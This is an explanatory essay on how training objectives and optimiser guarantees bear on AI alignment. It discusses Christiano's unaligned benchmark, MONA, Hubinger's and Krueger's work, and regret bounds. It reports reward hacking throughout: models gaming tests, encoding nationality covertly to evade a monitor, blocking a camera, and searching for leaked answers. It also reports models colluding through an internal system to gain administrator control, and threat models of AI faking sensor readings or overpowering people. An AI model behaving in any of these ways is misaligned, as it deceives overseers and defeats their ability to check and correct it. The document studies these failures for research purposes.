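Christiano's slides include a few lines of code that import reinforcement learning from a library called "capabilities". The remaining task is to write a function named "hopefully aligned agent", whose only input is an expert. According to the slides, the main difficulty is producing a reward function. Other researchers supply the learning algorithm and keep improving it, and the alignment researcher decides what to train it on.

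A trained network has no place where researchers can write in a goal, so the best-known proposals work mainly on the objective, including its data and feedback. Researchers also can't rely on a kind of AI that is easier to align unless it performs as well as the kind everyone else is building. They can still use tools for looking inside a network, and the findings can become part of the feedback.

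A proposal should also be testable on present systems, which give researchers the kind of concrete model Christiano preferred. He had earlier suggested a more abstract exercise, in which researchers are given black-box access to human-level abilities and have to write a program as useful as a well-motivated person who has them. He still liked the question, but it was imprecise, and the abilities people eventually built might not match the ones described in it.

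In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also argues for starting with what exists because it's hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solutions. One basic solution is RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains one model to predict how people will rate outputs and then trains the main system to earn high predicted ratings. He adds that most audiences won't be persuaded that RLHF fails on some speculative problem if nobody has implemented it or seen the problem occur.

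Passing a test today is weak evidence, however, because the reward button would pass every test if the learner were weak. A more useful test makes the overseer weak instead. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes having particular people oversee models that are already more capable than they are in some specific way, using techniques that should carry over to other subjects. For example, people with no medical training might supervise a model's medical advice, and doctors could then check whether the supervision worked. Nobody could do this check on a model that knew more medicine than every doctor, so researchers have to learn what they can from such experiments while experts are still ahead.

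### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

In March 2018 Christiano described a complete system that he expected to be both powerful and unsafe, and used it as a benchmark for his research. The system has three parts, which train in parallel.

The generative model learns to predict what the AI will do and observe next from everything that has happened so far. People score the sequences of actions and predicted observations that look most promising to the system, and the reward model learns to predict those scores. The third part plans in much the same way as AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A policy network suggests actions, a value network estimates how well things will go from a given point, and a tree search looks ahead through many possible sequences. The policy network then learns to suggest the action that the search found best, and the value network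 learns to predict the search's estimate.

Suppose such a system runs a warehouse and observes it through cameras and a stock list. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, such as ordering more goods, the generative model predicts what the cameras and the list will show next week, and the reward model predicts how people would score that result. The search compares this sequence with thousands of others and picks the best. The policy then learns to propose the chosen action sooner, so the search can look further ahead with the same computing power. Christiano thought a system like this could plausibly outcompete people decisively if its networks were very powerful.

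He expected it to go wrong even if every part did its job, because a sequence can look good to people without being good. The system has to deal with suppliers, budgets and transport to fill the warehouse, but it can make the warehouse look full with just the right numbers in the list and the right pictures from the cameras. What reaches the sensors is usually far less constrained than what can happen in the world, so faking a good result will often be easier than producing one.

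People could catch this by reading the actions, as long as they understood them. As plans grow more complicated, people would have to judge by the predicted observations alone. Christiano gave the example of an AI that cooperates with an outside attacker, who then quietly corrupts a sensor. This scheme would be hard to detect even if the AI were no smarter than a person. Because the search picks whichever sequence of actions scores best, it in effect searches for tricks that people won't notice.

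Christiano considered two ways to write a better reward and thought both were unworkable. The first rewards the system for keeping people in control, so that they can correct it later. But people can tell only whether they seem to be in control, and a capable system could take real control while keeping up the appearance. Its designers might check whether people get what they want when they later try to use their control, but that leads to the second option, rewarding good outcomes directly. People would then have to judge whole future worlds, shaped by decisions they haven't yet faced.

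The trained networks may also have learned the wrong goals, which leads to what Wijk calls malign failures. A value network that favours full shelves could score as well in training as one that favours supplying customers. Christiano expected networks to have a mixture of somewhat wrong goals and a desire to appear helpful as a way to achieve them. Many copies could then fail at once, and this would look like a conflict between people and their machines.

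The reward model can itself make mistakes on inputs it never saw in training. Suppose it is right about 999,999 plans out of a million and wrongly gives the remaining plan the top score. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never hit the mistake, but a search through all million for the highest-scoring plan will find it every time. Christiano added that the system can reach the strangest inputs only if it controls much of what it observes, which requires control over its surroundings. The mistakes it can exploit are therefore mostly ones it reaches by gaining influence.

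People can correct the reward model's mistakes on strange inputs by scoring those inputs and adding them to the training data, so Christiano saw serious trouble only if the model proved very hard to fix. In that case, repeated attempts to stop the system from controlling its observations might leave overpowering people as its only way to control them.

The limit test catches sequences that only look good, because a system that maximises human ratings would choose them. If the designer applies the test to the learned reward model instead of people's actual ratings, it also catches the model's mistakes on unseen inputs. A scheme can pass the test and still be unsafe if the trained networks have the wrong goals, because the test assumes that the system picks the highest-scoring output, and a system with other goals may not.

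The aligned counterpart has to be nearly as good as the benchmark and never do anything terrible. Much of the benchmark's advantage comes from plans that people wouldn't have thought of and can't follow. A counterpart that used only plans its overseers understood would avoid most of the risk, but it would be uncompetitive without this advantage. Christiano hoped that amplification would let overseers judge such plans with few extra resources. He also needed training that reliably removed bad behaviour, and a definition of "bad" precise enough to train against. He said only that his research had a chance of achieving this.

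### The criteria in 2018, 2020 and now

In 2018 Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out similar requirements in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed learning a reward model from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise the modelled reward. They wanted a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. The first two criteria closely match Christiano's, since they require methods to work for superhuman agents and cost no more than the alternatives. By "pragmatic" they meant that researchers needn't solve every safety problem, as long as they are confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

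That last standard is too weak for systems whose power is growing. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much harm each time, it is more aligned by a simple count of failures, even though it does five times as much harm overall. Leike and colleagues also assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. This is often true, but it can fail when people have to judge the outcome through sensors that the system can influence, as with the warehouse system.

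In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger, then at MIRI, judged each proposal by four criteria. The first is outer alignment, which means that people would like a model that was trying to optimise its training objective, and is close to the limit test. The second is inner alignment, which means that training would produce such a model. It covers cases the limit test misses, where the model learns the wrong goal. The other two are kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is competitive in training if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead, and competitive in performance if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

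Separating training competitiveness from performance competitiveness is useful because a proposal can do well on one and badly on the other. In "microscope AI", people train a model only to predict data, study what it has learned, and then make decisions themselves. Hubinger thought such models would probably be competitive to train, but doubted that better human understanding could replace AI agents in every job. In debate, by contrast, strong enough debaters could in theory help a judge answer extremely hard questions, but training them takes a lot of human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect.

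More recent agendas have kept some of these criteria and relaxed others. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) recommends concrete technical work that people can do today to prevent catastrophes from much more advanced AI. This keeps the demand for testability, although Anthropic also expects AI to have transformed the world by the time the research matters. In experiments from 2026, Anthropic pairs alignment failures such as deception and power seeking with small public models. Each failure has one set of tests to improve on, a second that is held back, and a third that measures capability. The capability tests are a modest check on competitiveness, since they can reveal when a repair makes the model less capable. Because the models are so small, the experiments can't show whether a repair would still work in a much stronger one.

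The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stayed closest to the original demands. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to analyse the computation a model has learned, estimate from it how often the model would behave catastrophically, and train the model until that estimate is low enough. ARC wants estimation methods that work for any architecture and hopes for a "manageable alignment tax", so it keeps the demands for scalability and competitiveness, but it does not treat the model as a black box. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that training has heavily optimised a model to look good to people, and may have optimised it to fool them, so its behaviour on a sample of inputs isn't a reliable guide to its behaviour on others.

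Carlsmith relaxes both criteria. A method doesn't have to work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or let careful developers keep pace with extremely reckless ones. It only has to leave careful developers competitive enough with their actual rivals to prevent a disaster. He adds that most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control of AI, so better information and shared safety techniques could make even a reckless one more careful.

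### Designing for a system that will never exist

Real optimisers stop short of the best model, so nobody will build a system that always picks the highest-scoring output. Christiano himself accepts that training on reward need not produce a system that is trying to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it in training. A critic can fairly object that researchers who apply the limit test reject methods because of how a hypothetical system would behave. Researchers who take the test too seriously may spend years on problems that no real system poses, or add protections that make their systems uncompetitive.

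The reply is that the method usually starts to fail well before the limit. In the party example, it fails as soon as the learner can write a bad plan that looks better to the user than a good one. That takes some skill at planning and persuasion, but far less than perfect optimisation. The limit test shows which way further training will push the system, so a designer can watch for the failure instead of relying on the system's good behaviour so far.

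Christiano also answered the complaint that this leads to exotic research on exotic failures. He wanted an ordinary training method that directs whatever abilities a model has towards good purposes. A model able to carry out an exotic attack should also be able to help defend against one, so the defences would become available about when people needed them.

Carlsmith's argument is harder to answer. He thinks people should aim to get safe help from the first superintelligent systems and let those systems work on controlling the next ones, rather than try to work out now how to control the most powerful AI possible. If those systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way to go further, people working alone today wouldn't have found one either.

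This is a good reason not to insist on the limit, but researchers still need a method that works for the first superintelligent helper. That helper would already be much better than its overseers at making advice look sound, and they would find its advice on aligning its successor hard to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly, so the problem of overseeing a smarter system had not really arrived. If so, good results with those models are weak evidence that a method would work for Carlsmith's helper. The limit test can't show how far beyond that point a method needs to work, but it can identify methods, like the reward button, that would fail before reaching it.

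## Which properties of the objective matter for safety

The limit test depends only on the objective, so it can pass one system and fail another that uses the same network. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair, trained at Google DeepMind from the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass its own tests. Both received exactly the same feedback, but training credited the first model's tests with the reward that its code went on to earn, and the second model's tests only with their own reward. The first model learned to write weak tests and poor code that passed them, while the second wrote better code.

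The two objectives differed only in how far ahead consequences counted. Four other properties of an objective matter as much: what it scores, whether the model can influence its own scoring, whether the overseer can recognise a good output, and how much judgement the developer can afford.

### What the objective scores

An objective can score outcomes, actions or resemblance to a teacher. If the model takes action a in situation s, the three scores are:

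- outcome: R(what happens after a)
- approval: A(s, a), the overseer's rating of the action itself
- imitation: log P(the teacher's action in s), where P is the probability that the model gave to that action

Christiano's example of an outcome objective is a decentralised autonomous organisation, a business that software runs without managers, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate people, whenever that was profitable. Christiano thought that such organisations would probably benefit people as long as the law could govern them, even if they reinvested all their profits. Shareholders could collect the value as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal. He worried that better AI would make the organisations more powerful than their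 owners or the police.

Suppose the organisation can cut its costs, which earns 5, or threaten a supplier, which earns 9. An overseer rates cost-cutting at 8 and the threat at 0. Human managers in the same position cut costs 95% of the time and threaten the supplier the other 5%. A system trained on profit makes the threat, and a system trained on approval cuts costs. A system trained by imitation scores best when it matches the managers' frequencies, so if it makes 1,000 such decisions a day, it makes about 50 threats.

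Imitation therefore copies the teacher's faults along with the teacher's skill. It also limits the quality of each action the system takes. Christiano's car, which copies human drivers' reaction delay, would never drive substantially better than they do. But an imitator can still work longer hours than its teacher, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it.

The delay would go away if the car were free to find its own way of avoiding crashes, riding smoothly and arriving quickly. But somebody would then have to weight those goals. If the objective subtracts one point for each minute of travel and 1,000 points for a crash, the car gains from any manoeuvre that saves a minute and adds a 1-in-2,000 risk of crashing, because the added risk lowers its expected score by only half a point. And no choice of weights helps with an effect nobody thought to list, such as frightening cyclists.

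Approval lies between the two. An overseer can approve an action that no person would have thought of, so the system can do better than a human teacher. It won't learn to threaten suppliers unless the overseer likes the threat or fails to recognise it as one.

### How far ahead the objective looks

The horizon is how far into the future the consequences counted by the objective reach. Reinforcement learning usually sets it through the discounted return,

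G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts equally whenever it arrives. At γ = 0 only the present step counts.

Suppose honest work pays 1 now and 1 at the next step, while tampering with the reward pays 0 now and then 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, honest work is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and tampering is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so training favours tampering. With γ = 0, the totals are 1 and 0, so training favours honest work. The two are equal when 1 + γ = 10γ, which gives γ = 1/9. Training therefore favours tampering even when γ is as low as 0.2.

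Discounting also never removes a distant reward completely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1,000 sixty steps away is still worth about 1.8, nearly as much as the honest work. A hard cut-off eliminates every reward that comes after it.

An objective that scores only the present step has a drawback, because most valuable work brings its benefits later. Such an objective gives a model no reason to plan, gather information or write a good test.

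### MONA: one step at a time, with a far-sighted overseer

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Tampering in the example above is a multi-step hack, because the first step earns nothing unless the model collects the 10 afterwards.

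Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts the horizon to a single step and has the overseer supply the foresight. In situation s, training favours

the action a with the largest r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Honest work gets an immediate reward of 1, and an overseer who expects it to bring in another 1 adds that, for a total of 2. The first step of tampering gets 0 immediately. An overseer who sees no use in it adds 0, and the model has nothing to gain from it. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the step is the start of a hack. It is enough that they don't expect any good to come of it.

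The model can still gain by misleading the overseer within a step. If it makes the first step of tampering look like a clever investment worth 5, the total is 5 and tampering again scores highest. Under MONA, the overseer therefore has to judge each step well rather than spot a scheme spread over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

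The researchers tried MONA in three small environments, each built to contain a multi-step hack. In the programming task, the model earned its first reward for writing tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Ordinary training led it to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code could pass. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on good tests the researchers had held back. This pattern appeared across ten training runs with each method. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers first told it that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

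In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Both the ordinary model and the MONA model learned to avoid the monitor's penalties, but the ordinary one scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

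The third environment is a simple grid on which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Pushing in one box as intended earns 0.94 if it takes 6 steps. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes, which earns 1.80 if it takes 20 steps. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural networks trained on this task. The ordinary network blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5% of cases, which the MONA network never did. The MONA network did the intended task in 99.9% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the ordinary network.

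These results show that the mechanism works when a hack needs several steps. They give little evidence about how often such hacks arise when large models are trained, because the researchers deliberately put one in each environment.

How the overseer forms their approval is critical. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The hack came back because the model learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a step seems good in advance, not on how it turned out. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task personally. In a less restrictive version, which the main experiments used, the overseer judges how useful the step looks if the AI carries on. An overseer who waits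 for the real result and scores each step by it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Because MONA ignores results, it can keep an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat a champion with the help of a move (the 37th of the game) that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. The reward in Go is exact, so giving up such moves only makes the agent play worse. In the programming task, however, the reward was flawed, and the model that earned less of it wrote better code. How much MONA hurts performance therefore depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think people can still mostly detect and patch reward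 hacking, but they want it ready for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

### Whether outputs can change their own scoring

Training on a fixed data set D lowers the loss L(f, D) by finding a better model f. If the model's outputs affect the data, the loss becomes L(f, D(f)), and training can lower the loss either by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early account of this problem. Its main example is a news site whose recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by understanding its users, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper showed that a short horizon may not prevent the second strategy, even though the benefit of changing who uses the site comes only later.

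In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but loses it a full point at the next step. A learner with a discount of 0 ought to defect every time, and the designers want it to, because defecting here means the learner is ignoring the future. Ordinary learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs several learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst with copies of the best. With this change, many learners cooperated with their future selves. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those whose earlier moves had set up good results.

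Cooperation can also persist because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to see cooperation and high reward together. With one standard algorithm and no selection between learners, this correlation was enough to keep cooperation at 80–90% in three of five runs.

The horizon in the formula is therefore only part of an objective's real horizon. A company that trains twenty recommenders on single clicks and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is selecting for effects over a month. The same could happen with MONA if a developer trained several models one step at a time and then chose between them by their long-run results.

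In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Because Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, the finding is only that population-based training made the change larger. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

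A prediction can affect the outcome it is scored against, even within a single step. Language models learn from existing text, so their predictions never affect the right answer during training. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that this leaves open what a model will do once people act on its predictions. The training data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account.

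Let F(p) be the probability that an event happens after people have read a forecast of p. A forecast is self-consistent if p = F(p), and there may be several such forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a share price. Suppose a forecast of a 10% chance of a fall leaves investors calm, and the price then falls 10% of the time, while a forecast of 99% starts a sell-off, and the price falls 99% of the time. Both forecasts give the correct probability, but the expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A model whose only objective is the accuracy of this one forecast therefore does better by forecasting 99% and starting the sell-off.

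More generally, such a model would push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If people refused to act on predictions that lead to terrible outcomes, the model would still have an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to its readers. Nor would refusal stop the share price from falling, since each investor who hears that the price will fall is still better off selling.

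Hubinger and colleagues consider three remedies. The first is to ask for predictions about a world in which nobody reads the prediction, for instance because people have promised to ignore it if a random number comes out a certain way. But other AI systems in that world may still guess what the model would have predicted, and people may act on those guesses. The second is to ask only about the past, which the model can't affect. That limits what one can ask, and the model still knows that somebody later built it. The third is to train a model that never considers the effects of its own predictions. They find this hard to define fully, and they don't know whether ordinary training would produce such a model. They conclude that the model probably has to predict worlds without powerful AI.

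This argument is about what accuracy rewards, and they don't claim that language models in general try to maximise accuracy. The influence people have seen since then is cruder and runs through the developer's own procedures. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, summarises OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned them more often. OpenAI then trained further models on those models' outputs, which passed on the habit without any model having to look ahead.

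Rogero also describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the holes and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Rogero thinks training during those months reinforced the habit of cooperating to find exploits. A designer who assumes that a model can't tamper with its training environment has to make sure that this is true.

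### Whether the overseer can tell good from good-looking

Let V(y) be how good an output y really is and r(y) the score it receives. The objective is sound in this respect if, among all the outputs the model can find, those with a higher r always have a higher V. Whether this holds depends on both the model and the overseer.

Coding offers the best measurements, because researchers can check afterwards whether a program that passed its tests really works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately. The researchers kept back tests that use the same features in combination, as a real user would. They measure reward hacking as

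gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-back tests passed).

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-back ones. Smaller models had larger gaps between the two. The gap probably overstates deliberate gaming, since an agent that honestly builds parts that don't fit together also produces one. Either way, the visible score was a poor guide to whether the program worked.

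*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code, or subverted the set-up of a task, instead of solving it. METR found that the models knew that users didn't want this, and rejected cheating when asked about it. Rogero reproduces METR's results from varying the instructions. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only the methods that the designer probably intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour.

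Rogero reports similar figures for 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes coding tools, had a model audit 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on a well-known set of software problems. The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful cases. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of the model's ability.

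Removing the answers may not stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, after cutting off the network and deleting all traces of later versions of the code. Nearly every model still went looking for answers, mostly on the hardest problems and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some went on to search the whole machine. Gui excluded routine browsing of a project's history, but his categories are still open to argument, since an engineer might list the installed libraries for innocent reasons. He believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This would explain why they search even when searching doesn't help, but he had no access to their training and couldn't test it.

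OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, tested the effect of training more directly. Rogero reports that they gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each prefer, then watched what it did when these preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grading program, and increasingly so as training went on.

It is unclear whether the problem gets worse as models get better. Rogero finds that more capable models generally hacked more in Cursor's data, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, showed no significant trend over time. All three commercial coding agents tested on it sometimes hacked, and they hacked far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only 9 of the 154 problems were ambiguous. A fixed benchmark may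 also miss a trend, because models seem to hack most when they are stuck and the same problems become easier for each new model.

These rates come mainly from tasks that researchers picked for being hard or easy to exploit, so they don't carry over to everyday use. Transluce, a research organisation, searched records of real coding sessions for models that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, it classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. That is far below 80%, but someone who runs fifty sessions a week could still expect about one severe case in that time.

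Rogero also counts a well-known medical case as reward hacking. A model learned to recognise pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. This doesn't fit the definition here, because the diagnoses the model trained on could all be correct, and an overseer with perfect judgement would have given it the same scores. The model did badly on unfamiliar scans because of what it had learned from those scores.

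### What feedback costs

Suppose a training run produces 10 million outputs and a careful judgement of each costs $2. Judging them all would cost $20 million, so a developer with $200,000 can afford to judge only 1% of them. The usual solution is to train a reward model on that 1% and use it to score the other 99%, which makes most of the objective a prediction of how people would have judged the outputs.

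If a training run needs N scores, each score costs c and the budget is B, people can supply at most a share B/(cN) of the scores directly. This share falls as runs get longer and outputs become harder to judge. A learned proxy, a model that stands in for the overseer, supplies the rest. Heath cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues showing that when training optimises hard against such a proxy, performance by the true standard rises and then falls, while the proxy's scores keep rising.

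MONA requires someone to rate each step, so a 50-step task needs 50 judgements, whereas an outcome objective needs one. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them. In practice, a developer would have to train a model to give most of the ratings.

Heath tried this in the camera environment. He trained one predictor to estimate how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour and another to estimate how likely it is to belong to the hack, and used the difference as the approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not learned much, and its behaviour is little evidence that the approval is safe. Even with more training, the second predictor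 would need examples that somebody has labelled as hacks, and the point of MONA was to do without an overseer who can recognise them.

Automatic checks are the least expensive kind of feedback. Gui notes that reinforcement learning on software tasks scales because a set of tests can score an agent's work without human judgement. The developer doesn't need a learned proxy, but the tests are themselves a proxy that somebody wrote in advance. Zhao and colleagues observe that coding agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the tests as the only oversight. Researchers have measured the most hacking with automatic checks, partly because hacking is easiest to measure there.

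The table compares five common objectives in their usual forms. A developer can change most of the entries, for instance by shortening the horizon of an automatically checked reward or by keeping the tests where the agent can't reach them.

| Objective | What it scores | Horizon | Can outputs change the data or feedback? | Can the overseer tell good from good-looking? | Cost of feedback, and reliance on a learned proxy |
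|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Match with existing text | One token | Not while the text is fixed; yes if people act on the predictions or later training data include the model's outputs | Nobody judges quality, so false text counts as much as true text | Very cheap; no learned proxy |
| Imitation | Match with a teacher's actions | Usually one action | Hardly, if the demonstrations are recorded in advance | Nobody judges quality, so the model copies the teacher's mistakes | The teacher's time; little or no learned proxy |
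| Human-preference reward | Outputs that people rate highly | Usually one answer, sometimes a conversation | Yes, by flattering or misleading the people who rate them | Often not, on subjects the raters don't know well | Expensive; a reward model supplies most scores |
| Automatically checked reward | Outcomes, such as tests passed | The whole task, often many steps | Yes, if the agent can reach the tests or the scoring code | Only as far as the checks cover the task | Cheap for each output; no learned proxy, but the checks are a written one |
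| One-step approval (MONA) | Each action's expected merit | One step | Only by misleading the overseer within a step | Only if the steps are small enough to judge | Expensive, with a rating for every step; probably a large learned proxy at scale |

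## What must be assumed about the optimiser

Even a sound objective is useless if training doesn't find a model that does well on it. A black-box safety argument therefore needs a guarantee about what the optimiser returns.

Christiano had already taken this approach in *The Steering Problem* (2014), an exercise in building a useful program from human-level abilities. Real AI research produces tangled abilities without simple guarantees, so he modelled them as black boxes "with well-defined contracts".

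Each contract states how well a box performs compared with a person whom Christiano calls Hugh. A question-answerer receives a statement, such as a prediction about an election, and returns a probability. It is at Hugh's level if its judgements are never predictably worse than his. A learner receives a series of labelled examples and predicts the next label. On average, it must do at least as well as Hugh would after the same series. A reinforcement learner acts and collects rewards. Its expected future performance must be as good as Hugh's, whatever it has observed so far.

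Christiano also considered a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. Such a box matches Hugh on every task that someone can state precisely. For example, it could play perfect chess by searching every possible game. It is much less clear how the box would help someone run an academic conference well, because nobody can write down exactly what "well" means. A program that maximised attendees' satisfaction scores would design the conference around the survey, and unlimited computation would only make it better at raising the scores.

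A guarantee about an optimiser is always relative to an objective, and it also has to cover the optimiser's mistakes. In a follow-up, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano listed candidate solutions for several kinds of black box and admitted that they relied on "nice" assumptions. Training errors had to be very small or come mostly at the start, or else no small set of decisions could be "make or break".

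### From the exact optimum to a good test score

The strongest guarantee is that the optimiser returns the exact optimum, the model with the best score in the class. The limit test assumes this, but no practical optimiser achieves it for a large neural network.

Low regret is a weaker guarantee. Suppose a learner makes decisions in T rounds and may change after each one. In round t it uses the model f_t, and s_t(f) is the score that a model f would get in that round. The learner's average regret is

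R = (1/T) × [the largest value of s₁(f) + … + s_T(f) for any single f in the model class − (s₁(f₁) + … + s_T(f_T))].

Average regret is how much the learner lost per round by not using the best fixed strategy all along. A bound on it is useful because it can hold for any sequence of inputs, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing the learner's latest model. When the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), gradient descent's average regret after T rounds is at most 3DG/(2√T), where D is the greatest distance between two settings of the weights and G is the steepest slope. If D times G is 1, it takes 22,500 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.01 and 90,000 to bring it down to 0.005.

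The weakest common guarantee is a good score on held-out data, meaning examples the developer kept out of training. It covers only inputs like those examples, and it doesn't compare the model with the best one available. A model that gets 97% of held-out questions right may be the best in its class or much worse than the best. Much of practical machine learning relies on this guarantee.

The regret bound for gradient descent assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar anyway. He argues that if gradient descent misses the best model, this holds back unaligned systems as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned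 one. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture, and said he would revise his view if others didn't. This is a reasonable working hypothesis, but it means a safety argument for a real network assumes low regret without proof.

### What low regret allows

Suppose a learner answers questions, and every dishonest answer scores at least 0.5 less than the best fixed strategy would have scored on the same question. Suppose also that no other answer scores more than that strategy. If the learner gives m dishonest answers in T rounds, its total regret is at least 0.5m. With an average regret of 0.01, its total regret is 0.01T, so

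0.5m ≤ 0.01T, which gives m/T ≤ 0.02.

At most 2% of the answers can be dishonest. The calculation doesn't depend on how the learner works.

The limit on dishonest answers depends on both suppositions. If the penalty for a dishonest answer is only 0.05, because the overseer can barely recognise one, the same average regret of 0.01 allows 20% of answers to be dishonest. If the penalty is 0.5 but honest answers can beat the best fixed strategy by 0.1, the learner can use those gains to offset its losses from dishonest ones. With m dishonest answers out of T, the condition becomes 0.5m − 0.1(T − m) ≤ 0.01T, which allows just over 18%. The regret measures the optimiser's performance, whereas the penalty comes from the objective, and a good optimiser can't make up for a penalty that is too small.

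Whether 2% is tolerable depends on what a single answer can do. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. To make this precise, he lets ρ be the most that any one decision can cost and k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant times

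ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10, retraining lags by 100 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the bound for a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring.

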